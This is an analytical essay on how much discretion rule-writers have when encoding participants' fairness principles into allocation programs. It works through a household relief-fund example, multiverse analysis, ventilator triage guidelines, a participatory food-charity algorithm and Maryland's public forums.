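The model and the panel would write different rules, even though both apply the participants' principles. When the principles conflict, the model usually puts contribution first, while the panel usually puts need first. If we check only the cases in which the principles agree, we miss this difference, and the model looks more reliable than the panel.

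When participants choose against principles that agree, they may have been careless, or the list may be missing a principle. If the panel's four exceptions all involve households with a disabled member, participants probably care about something that the specifier's definitions of need and contribution leave out.

These measures also depend on how the specifier first interprets the principles. With a floor of 600 per person, C is 250 short per person and B is 200 short. C has also paid in more, so both principles favour C. If the specifier measures need per household instead, B is 800 short and C is 500 short, so need favours B and the principles conflict. A specifier who prefers B therefore goes against the principles if need is measured per person, but exercises legitimate discretion if it is measured per household.

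*Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared the fairness judgements of people and models. It found that models applied stricter standards than people and that the models' criteria depended on how the question was worded. Since it tested judgements about one's own share, it doesn't show that models would write stricter rules for dividing a fund among others. The effect of wording is more relevant here because, if it also occurs when models write rules, two specifiers could give the same model the same principles and get different rules by phrasing their requests differently.

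### Do better instructions, examples and review solve the problem?

Defenders of automated rules can reply that much of this disagreement is avoidable. The speed-limit researchers recommended a written specification, rigorous testing, a body to set standards, and code that anyone can inspect. The low error rate in the Italian experiment also suggests that trained people with shared guidelines can do well.

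Instructions can make programs more alike. If a specification defines consecutive readings above the limit as one offence, programmers no longer have to decide how to count them, because the specification's writer already has. With perfect instructions, 52 programmers would produce identical results, and all the discretion would belong to whoever wrote the instructions. That is an improvement if the writer has authority to decide and the public can read the instructions, but it doesn't make the rule any more faithful to what participants said.

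Examples help only if they cover cases where the possible rules give different results. Suppose the instructions include only the correct payments for the fund of 2,000. A floor-first split produces those payments, and so does the 80-20 mix of shortfall and contribution. With a fund of 4,000, A gets 960 and B gets 1,040 under the floor-first split, while A gets 320 and B gets 1,680 under the mix. A second example with a larger fund would have exposed the difference.

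The evidence on review is mixed. Datla and colleagues tested having one model criticise the extracted rules and another repair them. The table shows how closely the results matched the human version, with 1 as the best possible score.

| | GPT-5-mini | With review | GPT-4o-mini | With review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the passages | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Who must act | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
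| What they must do | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Under which conditions | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Overall similarity of content | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Review slightly raised overall similarity for both models but made GPT-4o-mini's account of what people must do considerably worse. Both are small models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may review more reliably.

Human review can also miss errors. The bankruptcy teams didn't notice their own, even when one member knew the law. A reviewer who starts from the finished program may also accept the interpretation built into it without considering another.

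Two specifiers should probably write the rule independently and then compare the results. Cristani and colleagues found that coding took about four seconds per character, so a second version of a one-page rule of 1,800 characters would take only about two hours. Running both versions on the same households shows where their results differ. The two specifiers should have different backgrounds, and at least one of them should have attended the consultation. Two programmers who rely on the written summary could easily misread it in the same way.

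## How can the specifier's share of the result be measured?

Comparing the programs of two specifiers shows how two people used their discretion. A sensitivity analysis shows how much discretion they had, by recalculating the result under every encoding that someone could defend. It has four steps:

1. List the choices that the stated principles leave open.
2. List the defensible options for each choice.
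3. Calculate the payments for every combination of options, leaving out combinations that contradict themselves.
4. Report each claimant's range of payments, how often the ranking changes, and which choice causes most of the variation.

### Four encodings of one sentence

The participants in the household example said, "everyone should have enough, and those who paid in should get something for it." Suppose the specifier could set the floor at either 1,000 per household or 600 per person, and could combine the principles either floor-first or half-and-half. That makes four encodings, with payments rounded to the nearest whole number.

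| Encoding | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household floor, floor-first | 460 | 90 | 570 | 880 |
| Household floor, half-and-half | 491 | 100 | 573 | 836 |
| Person floor, floor-first | 160 | 840 | 620 | 380 |
| Person floor, half-and-half | 400 | 600 | 613 | 388 |

B's payment ranges from 90 to 840, while C's ranges only from 570 to 620. The choice between a household floor and a person floor affects B's payment more than the choice between floor-first and half-and-half. B gets an average of 95 with a household floor and 720 with a person floor, a difference of 625. B's average is 465 under floor-first and 350 under half-and-half, a difference of 115.

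The same comparison can be expressed as a share of the variance, which also works when a choice has more than two options:

share = (variance of the averages for each option) / (variance of all the payments)

B's averages of 95 and 720 each lie 312.5 from its overall average of 407.5, so their variance is 312.5², or about 97,656. The variance of B's four payments is about 104,869, so the choice of unit accounts for 93% of it and the choice of form for 3%. The other 4% is an interaction, meaning the effect of one choice depends on the other. Statisticians use these shares to test composite indices, such as country rankings that add up weighted indicators.

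| Household | Range | Average effect of the unit | Average effect of the form | Share of variance due to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 to 491 | 195 | 135 | 57% |
| B | 90 to 840 | 625 | 115 | 93% |
| C | 570 to 620 | 45 | 2 | 98% |
| D | 380 to 880 | 474 | 18 | over 99% |

Running every combination, instead of changing one choice at a time, shows how the choices interact. Switching from floor-first to half-and-half raises B's payment by 10 with the household floor but lowers it by 240 with the person floor. A specifier who tried the switch only with the household floor might conclude that the form hardly matters to B.

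C's range is narrow, but the ranking of the households changes with the choice of floor. D receives the most under both household floors, B under one person floor and C under the other. C always gets more than A, but each of the other five pairs of households changes order at least once.

The specifier's share can be summarised as the percentage of the fund whose recipients depend on the choice of encoding. The households' lowest payments across the four encodings are 160, 90, 570 and 380, which add up to 1,200. That money goes to the same households whichever encoding the specifier picks. The specifier's choice determines who gets the other 800, or 40% of the fund.

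The "unit" choice in this example changes both the unit and the height of the floor. A fuller analysis would list these as separate choices.

### Multiverses and specification curves

The procedure comes from psychology, where many researchers worried that published findings depended on arbitrary decisions about how to prepare the data. Steegen et al. (2016) named it multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, because each combination of decisions produces its own version of the data.

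"Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis" repeats the analysis of two studies under different combinations of reasonable data-processing choices. The studies, by another team, had reported that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. That team had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, whom to exclude, and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single. For the first study, five such decisions gave 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. The reported effect was statistically significant in only 7 of the remaining 120. For the second study, it was significant in 88 of 210 combinations.

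In the second study, much of the variation came from the ambiguous answer about dating. The effect mostly disappeared when women who gave that answer counted as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer question would have removed this choice. A specifier can likewise use the results to decide what to ask participants next. If participants say that "everyone" means every person, B's range shrinks to between 600 and 840. If they choose a form instead, B's range is still at least 500.

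Choosing one encoding before seeing the data is a weaker remedy. Steegen et al. make this point about preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance. Preregistration stops them from picking the analysis with the most convenient result, but it doesn't show whether other reasonable analyses would have given a different result.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a chart that sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks below each one which decisions produced it. They illustrated it with a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, running 1,728 analyses with estimates that ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates had the same direction as the original claim, but very few were statistically significant, and only an unusual combination of decisions produced a negative one. A chart for household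 B would show two low payments with the household floor marked below them, and two high payments with the person floor marked below them.

Simonsohn and colleagues also test whether the results as a whole could be due to chance. This test has no equivalent for a relief fund, because the 1,728 analyses all estimate one real effect, while there is no true payment to B for the four encodings to estimate. B's average of 407.5 is therefore not a best guess at what B deserves.

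### Fairness scores that depend on the scorer

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, brought multiverse analysis to algorithmic fairness. Their case study used census data to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as the type of model and whether to sort ages into bands, gave 61,440 combinations. For each one, they measured how much the true and false positive rates differed between racial groups, and the results ranged from 0 (no difference) to 1, the maximum.

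They then calculated shares of variance much like those for household B. How the data was split into training and testing sets accounted for 38% of the variation, which surprised the researchers. The cutoff, which determines how high a score must be to count as a positive prediction, accounted for only 8% alone, but its interaction with the split accounted for another 31%. Cutoffs are often set by how many people a program can afford to help, so they may be chosen without anyone considering their effect on fairness.

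Simson and colleagues also left each model unchanged and varied only how they evaluated it. They could treat all minorities as one group or separately, drop some groups, or test the model on only part of the population, which gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. For about 95% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. Someone could therefore make an unfair model look fair by picking a flattering evaluation, which they call "fairness hacking".

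These ranges probably overstate the discretion of a careful designer. The researchers included some practices they strongly discourage, such as leaving racial groups out of the evaluation, to show the damage these cause. Some groups were also so small that one or two predictions can produce an extreme difference, and the smallest made up about 0.01% of the training data. The study covers a single case, so another program might be most sensitive to other decisions.

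The study also suggests that a large number of combinations need not be an obstacle, because a random 1% of them gave almost the same shares as the full set for the most important decisions. The sample was much less reliable for ranking the minor ones. For a fund with seven open choices and three options for each, a computer can run all 2,187 encodings.

### Different ventilator rules for the same patients

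During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and hospitals had rules for deciding who would get a ventilator if there were too few. Researchers have since run several of these rules on the same patients.

*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) compared two guidelines using records of 40,439 intensive care admissions from 2014 and 2015. Both guidelines rely on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure across six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. New York State's guideline gives the lowest priority to patients with certain conditions, such as an unwitnessed cardiac arrest, and to those with high SOFA scores. The original White and Lo guideline excludes nobody outright, but adds points for serious chronic illness to points for the SOFA score.

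New York's rule gave the lowest priority to 3,612 admissions, and White and Lo's rule gave it to 1,738. Only 655 admissions were in both groups, or 14% of the 4,695 that at least one rule put last. The two rules still agreed 90% of the time on whether an admission belonged in the lowest group, mainly because most admissions were in neither. Reporting only the overall rate of agreement can therefore hide how much the choice of rule matters to the people most at risk.

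The researchers also had to choose which SOFA score to use, since a patient's condition changes during the first day. They mainly used the first measurements, then repeated the analysis with the worst ones, which changed the score for 60% of admissions. The table shows the percentage in the lowest group.

| Rule | First measurements | Worst measurements |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | 8.9 | 11.3 |
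| White and Lo | 4.3 | 5.7 |

By the same arithmetic as for household B, switching the rule changes the average by 5.1 percentage points and switching the measurements changes it by 1.9. The choice of rule was a policy decision, and the two guidelines differ partly because their writers disagreed about what should count. The choice of measurements, which looks like a technical detail, also moved hundreds of people into the lowest group. New York's guideline omitted patients with a SOFA score of exactly 7. Wunsch and colleagues gave them the highest priority, but another programmer could have put them in the group below.

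None of these admissions took place during a shortage, so a patient with low priority might still have received a ventilator. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, built a more realistic comparison from the records of 2,365 patients on ventilators in a New York hospital system in spring 2020. Their program simulates eight strategies day by day, including a lottery and first come, first served. Rationing starts when patients need more than 250 ventilators, which is 95% of what the system had before the pandemic. The researchers are publishing the survival results separately, but their account of how they programmed the rules is informative without them.

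For example, New York's guideline excludes patients whose dangerously low blood pressure doesn't respond to treatment, and patients with "any other conditions" that would kill them almost at once. Walsh and colleagues marked both criteria as impossible to implement. Wunsch and colleagues had found stand-ins for both in their records, and each applied to about 0.7% of admissions. The two teams encoded the same official text differently, possibly because their databases held different information.

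Walsh and colleagues also assumed that every patient denied a ventilator would die, then checked what would happen if 10% or 30% of those who had survived in reality lived without one. This tests an uncertain fact rather than a reading of the rule. The two kinds of test are worth reporting separately, because medical research could settle how many patients would survive but not how to read a guideline.

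Other comparisons show where disagreement is likely to be greatest. *Winning the Lottery* (2025) compared six American protocols. All used the SOFA score, but Maryland's treated scores above 14 as a sign of a poor prognosis, while New York's threshold was 11. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) simulated several protocols at different levels of scarcity. According to their correction, the number of lives saved differed most between protocols when there was about one bed for every two patients. When nearly everyone or hardly anyone can get a bed, the choice of rule changes fewer outcomes. A specifier should therefore repeat the analysis for several fund sizes, since a range calculated for one year's budget may not hold for the next.

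### Who decides what is defensible?

All these measurements depend on the second step, the list of defensible options. Someone has to write that list, which seems to reintroduce the discretion being measured. Specifiers could make a rule look robust by listing only encodings that produce the same result, or arbitrary by adding absurd ones.

The household fund shows how much this matters. Suppose the specifier also considers a floor of 600 per household. Only D, with an income of 300, is below it. Under floor-first, the four households would receive 680, 170, 510 and 640. Under half-and-half, they would receive 400, 100, 300 and 1,200, because the entire half set aside for need would go to D.

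| Encodings on the list | C's range | Share of the fund that depends on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 570 to 620 | 40% |
| The four, plus floor-first at 600 per household | 510 to 620 | 43% |
| The four, plus both forms at 600 per household | 300 to 620 | 54% |

Adding one more encoding makes the range of C's payment over six times as wide, although the payment had looked almost unaffected by the specifier's choices. Whether that encoding belongs on the list is debatable. It follows "half for need" literally, but it gives D 1,000 for a shortfall of 300, which someone who only wanted everyone to have enough would probably reject.

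Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will disagree about which analyses are reasonable. They offer three tests: an analysis should fit the theory, be statistically valid, and not duplicate another on the list. For a fund, an encoding should fit what participants said, run on the available data, and differ from the others in a way that could matter. The first test leaves the most room for disagreement. In a guide to multiverse analysis, Short et al. (2026) note that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong basis in theory. A specifier working from one sentence has even less guidance.

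Duplicates don't affect a claimant's range, but they do affect averages and shares of variance. With the fund of 2,000, an 80-20 mix of shortfall and contribution produces the same payments as floor-first with a person floor. Listing both would raise B's average from 407.5 to 494. Half the encodings pay B at least 600, but it would be misleading to call that a 50% chance, because the percentage depends on how many variants of each idea the specifier thought of.

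Having an independent panel write the list could limit the specifier's control, but panels can disagree too. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (2020) reviewed the guidelines of 26 states and found that 11 recommended excluding some patients entirely, while 3 advised against excluding whole categories. A panel from one of those 3 states might reject a rule that another state had officially adopted. The fund could use two or three panels and report two ranges for each claimant, one for the encodings that every panel accepts and one for those that at least one panel accepts. If the panels disagreed only about the half-and-half split at 600 per household, C's ranges would be 510 to 620 and 300 to 620. Readers could then see how much of the uncertainty depends on a disputed encoding.

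Another option is to let participants veto encodings that misrepresent what they meant. They know what they meant better than any panel does, but they may also veto encodings that pay them too little. Suppose each of the four households could veto the original encoding that pays it least. A and D would veto floor-first with a person floor, and B and C would veto floor-first with a household floor. Only the half-and-half encodings would be left, although "enough" fits floor-first better. Vetoes are more trustworthy when participants judge invented households or are not claimants themselves. Even then, vetoes can only remove encodings already on the list, so participants also need a way to add new ones.

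The specifier can also publish every rejected encoding with its payments and the reason for rejecting it. Some of these reasons can be tested. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023) applied New York's rule to 674 patients from the surge of spring 2020. Of the patients who would have lost or been denied a ventilator, 44% would have survived with one. Of the patients with a new breathing tube who would have received a reallocated ventilator, only 35% survived. If a rule is meant to save more lives, this result is a good reason to reject it, though results from one surge may not apply to another disease or hospital.

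Publishing the rejected encodings lets outsiders put one back and see what changes. The list can't include an encoding that nobody thought of, and few outsiders will have the households' data, which the fund may have to keep private. The fund could release data on invented households with similar incomes and sizes so that anyone could test another encoding.

These remedies don't make the list neutral, but without a list, readers see only one set of payments and don't know there was anything to dispute. Simonsohn and colleagues argue that comparing the listed encodings also helps people see where they disagree. Two critics may find that they accept the same encodings but reported different ones, or that they disagree about what the participants meant.

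### A wide range is not evidence of abuse

B's range of 750 measures how much the specifier could have changed B's payment, but not why the specifier chose a particular amount. Suppose the specifier picks floor-first with a person floor, which pays B 840, the most under any of the original four rules. A friend of B's might pick it because it pays B the most, while someone who has never met B might pick it because they take "everyone" to mean every person and "enough" to mean a floor, and the payments would be the same.

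Evidence of abuse has to come from elsewhere, such as a record showing that the specifier compared the payments before choosing or had ties to a household. A pattern over many decisions can also raise suspicion. If five unrelated choices each had two equally defensible options and the specifier always took the one that was better for B, the probability of that happening by coin flips would be 1 in 32. But a specifier who sincerely gives priority to large families would produce the same pattern, so it justifies asking questions but doesn't prove abuse.

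A narrow range doesn't rule out abuse by the specifier either. The list may leave out encodings that would have widened the range, or the specifier may have manipulated the data. If the specifier recorded C's contribution as 300 when C had paid in nothing, every encoding would use the false figure, and C's range could still be small.

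## Can participants make the remaining choices themselves?

Participants can make some of the choices that their principles leave open, though someone still has to decide what to ask them. In Pittsburgh, for example, people connected to a food charity built its allocation algorithm. In Maryland, by contrast, members of the public discussed who should get scarce ventilators, and experts then wrote the rule.

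### A food charity's algorithm

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, observe that even people who agree on a moral principle tend to disagree about the metrics, thresholds and trade-offs that a program needs. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes on surplus food from shops and other donors. For each donation, a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. The dispatchers often chose for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread donations more evenly, but that could mean longer drives for volunteers.

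The 23 participants were three charity staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. They could express their views in two ways.

- **Judging cases.** Participants chose between two invented organisations in 40 to 50 random pairs. Eight factors described each organisation, including travel time, local poverty and the weeks since its last donation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices.
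- **Stating rules.** Participants gave points to each factor directly, tried their rule on a few pairs and adjusted it.

Fifteen people completed every stage. They answered 50 new pairs, and the researchers showed them how their two models would have decided, without saying which was which. Ten preferred the model fitted to their choices and five preferred the rule they had written. On average, the fitted models predicted 83% of the new answers and the written rules predicted 78%. One man kept his written rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions.

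The method also affected what people said they wanted. One staff member gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but more to travel time when she judged cases, because the cases reminded her of daily operations. A specifier who offers only one of these methods may therefore influence the answer.

### Combining the models by vote

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda vote combines the rankings. With *m* organisations, the organisation in place *k* on a ranking gets *m* − *k* points, and the one with the most points in total comes first.

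All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each staff member had over eight times as many votes as each donor.

These weights can decide who gets the food. Suppose the staff rank the nearest of three organisations first and the poorest last, while the other groups all rank the poorest first and the nearest second. Under the participants' weights, the nearest wins by 146 points to 108. If the four groups had equal weights, the poorest would win by 150 to 125.

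The program shows a dispatcher the top twelve organisations and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

### What the designers still decided

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which factors can count | The researchers, who kept those that people often mentioned in earlier interviews and that had reliable data |
| How much each factor counts | Each participant |
| The form of the fitted models | The researchers, after testing more complicated ones |
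| The voting method | The researchers |
| How many votes each group has | The participants |
| Who takes part | The researchers, from people who answered the charity's email |

Participants approved of the Borda vote, but three found it hard to think of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence that they would have chosen it.

The researchers did not include the people who eat the food. They explain that these clients usually know nothing about how the donations travel, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

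### Did the algorithm do better?

*WeBuildAI* compares the finished algorithm's results on 1,760 donations that the charity received over five months in 2018 with the dispatchers' own decisions.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Gini coefficient, from 0 (equal) to 100 | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance in miles | 6.15 | 5.5 |

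The algorithm improved on the dispatchers in every row, but this was a simulation, so it can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips or the organisations could have used the food. It also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement, because the researchers did not test an algorithm they had designed alone. Choosing organisations at random lowered the Gini coefficient even further, to 32, but did nothing to favour poorer areas.

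Participants said in interviews that being involved made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in the charity. One volunteer still considered the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and income. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, and they discovered that they themselves disagreed about whether to favour large organisations.

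### Maryland's ventilator forums

*Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports on 15 half-day forums that 324 people attended between 2012 and 2014. Eight forums were for the general public and seven for health and disaster workers. Participants discussed six principles for allocating ventilators in a severe influenza pandemic, then said how often each should be used.

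At two meetings in 2015, experts turned the findings into recommendations. The *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* by Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2017) turned these into a scoring system, in which the patient with the lowest score gets the ventilator.

| Principle | "Often" or "always", from the forums | What the experts made of it |
|---|---|---|
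| Most likely to survive the illness | 71% | 1 to 4 points, depending on the SOFA score |
| Likely to live longest afterwards | 56% | 3 points if death is likely within a year |
| Value to others in the pandemic | 48% | No effect on the score |
| Has lived through the fewest stages of life | 30% | First tie-break, with age bands starting at 0, 50, 70 and 85 |
| First come, first served | 21% | Possible last tie-break |
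| Lottery | 4% | Preferred last tie-break |

The emphasis on survival and the wish to combine several principles came from the forums, but the experts set every number in the score. They also changed the order of the principles, so age can decide a case but value to others cannot, and they preferred the least popular principle for the final tie-break.

One reason for these changes is that participants could not agree on what "value to others" meant, and some were thinking of people who could help rebuild society after the disaster. Another is that many feared the rule would repeat existing inequalities. The experts responded by giving points only for illnesses likely to kill within a year. Because poor people and people of colour more often have several serious illnesses, the score doesn't distinguish between one illness and several, or between mild and moderate ones.

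Other choices are harder to trace to either the forums or medical evidence. In one of the framework's examples, a 45-year-old with a SOFA score of 15 gets 4 points. A 74-year-old with a SOFA score of 7 and advanced cancer gets 1 point for the SOFA score and 3 for the cancer, so the two tie at 4 and the younger patient wins on age. If the cancer counted for 2 points, the older patient would win with the lower total. The framework gives no reason for assigning 3 points to the cancer. It also states that the highest possible total is 5, although its table allows 7, so a programmer would have to ask which is right.

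Even the forums' ranking depended on who attended. When asked which principle should come first, the general public preferred survival of the current illness to long-term survival, by 35% to 29%. Health and disaster workers preferred long-term survival by 55% to 23%, which was enough to put it first overall. Black participants were less likely than white participants to support saving the most years of life and more likely to support first come, first served.

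Several organisations negotiated a later framework for Maryland in 2021 and 2022, and MHECN (2022), a network of hospital ethics committees, recommended it.

### Four ways to return choices to participants

A specifier who can't run a year-long project has simpler options.

| Remedy | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Show participants the outcomes before they confirm a principle | Whether they accept what the principle does | Calculations and more meeting time |
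| Let them vote on thresholds | How far their views differ, and which number has support | A separate question for each number, and results that may not fit together |
| Publish a log of each choice and its reason | Who decided what, and why | Little money, but the specifier must write it while working |
| Publish the range of results beside the chosen rule | How much the choices matter to each claimant | Running many encodings, and perhaps some confidence in the rule |

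Showing participants the outcomes catches misunderstandings that a discussion of principles would miss. For example, participants who support a higher floor to help household D may change their minds when they see that raising the floor from 500 to 600 per person lowers D's payment. The specifier still chooses which outcomes to show, so participants should be able to ask for others.

**Voting on a threshold** works best when the group adopts the median proposal. If five people propose floors of 400, 500, 600, 600 and 1,000, the median is 600 and the average is 620. If the last person asks for 5,000 instead, the average rises to 1,420 but the median stays at 600, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating.

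Separate votes can still produce an impossible rule. Suppose three participants vote on three proposals for a fund of 2,000: a floor of 500 per person, which costs 900, a reserve of 600 for rewarding contributions, and a reserve of 600 for late applicants. Each participant supports a different pair of proposals, and the fund could cover any pair. All three proposals pass by 2 votes to 1, but together they cost 2,100. Participants should therefore vote on complete rules, or at least confirm the combination afterwards.

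**A choice log** for the household fund might contain this entry: "Floor of 600 per person. Alternative: 1,000 per household. Reason: participants said 'everyone'. Decided by the programmer." A participant who reads it can reply that "everyone" meant every household. Without a log, designers may never state such reasons. But a log gives participants power only if someone has to respond to their objections.

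B will learn from the published range that other defensible encodings would have paid it far less than the 840 it will receive. This may lead to more appeals, but it also shows which questions are worth the participants' time. The choice between a household floor and a person floor is worth a meeting, but a choice that changes payments by 5 probably isn't.

Almost any program has the resources to keep the log and report the range. But these only disclose the specifier's choices, whereas showing participants the outcomes and holding votes can change those choices.

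### Can participants do this well?

Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, repeated the Maryland forums with 30 people in Texas. Some felt unqualified to say when a hospital may take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, and several wanted doctors to decide. Technical details can also mislead people who feel confident, as the experiment on the order of filling reserved places showed. But the food charity's participants built models they recognised as their own, although none had a background in programming. They had only eight factors to consider, and that study's researchers concede that a program with hundreds of factors would need new methods.

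Participants may also judge a rule by what they gain from it. With a floor of 600 per person, households B and C would receive more under the floor-first split, and A and D more under half-and-half. If each household has one vote and chooses the larger payment, the vote is tied 2–2. If each person has a vote, floor-first wins 6–2, because B has four members and C has two. The result therefore depends on whether the unit is the household or the person, which is one of the choices participants were supposed to make. Using invented households makes selfish voting harder.

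The food charity offers some evidence that people can look beyond their own interests. Donors gave themselves the fewest votes, or tied for the fewest, and volunteers cared less about short drives than the staff expected. But everyone involved was helping a charity by choice and had little at stake, so people competing for money they need may behave differently.

A long process loses participants. Eight of the 23 participants in Pittsburgh dropped out before comparing the model fitted to their answers with a rule of their own, mostly because their schedules or jobs changed. The final algorithm still used their fitted models, so about a third of its models had never been checked this way. A shorter process would keep more people but give them less time to reconsider, and about half of the Maryland participants changed their minds about reallocating ventilators during the discussion.

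The people who finish may not represent those the rule affects. Almost all the food charity's participants were white, and 63% of the members of the public at the Maryland forums had a college degree. Neither project used a random sample. Paying participants and holding meetings at weekends, as Maryland did, helps some people attend, but a relief fund's poorest claimants may still lack the time.

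### Who may legitimately decide?

The case for leaving some choices to officials is strongest when participants want something that would violate other people's rights. Some people at the Maryland forums thought prisoners should have lower priority, and others did not want patients from neighbouring states to use Maryland's ventilators. Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues argue that public opinion varies between groups and over time, so it can't establish by itself what should be done.

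Officials can also correct a rule quickly when the facts change. Elected officials already have a mandate from the whole population, including people who never attend a forum. Voters can remove them and courts can overrule them, whereas nobody can hold 23 volunteers responsible for a bad rule. This argument supports officials only if they are accountable, so it is much weaker for a programmer whose choices nobody reviews, or for a panel of experts that presents a value judgement as a medical one.

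Supporters of participation can reply that having a say matters even if it doesn't improve the outcome. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, mention a woman who left court angry because the judge never heard her argument, even though he had dismissed her traffic ticket. They define an equal say as each of *n* people controlling 1/*n* of the probability of the final choice and placing it on their favourite option. Under this rule, if the eight members of the four households voted as above, the fund would use floor-first with a probability of 75% and half-and-half with 25%, whereas a majority vote would give the two people in the minority no influence.

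Caiata and colleagues prove that this kind of fairness can conflict with getting the best or most equal outcomes. Their work is mathematical, and they don't test whether people would accept such a lottery. Many might prefer a predictable rule, particularly if they need the money for rent.

Participants may not want equal influence over every choice either. At the food charity, 13 of 15 gave the staff the most votes because the staff knew the whole operation. Delegating a choice is different from never hearing about it. The fund could ask participants which choices they want to make, have officials make the rest and publish their reasons, and let participants reopen any choice that turns out to have a large effect. Officials would still need the power to refuse a discriminatory rule, but should have to explain each refusal in public.
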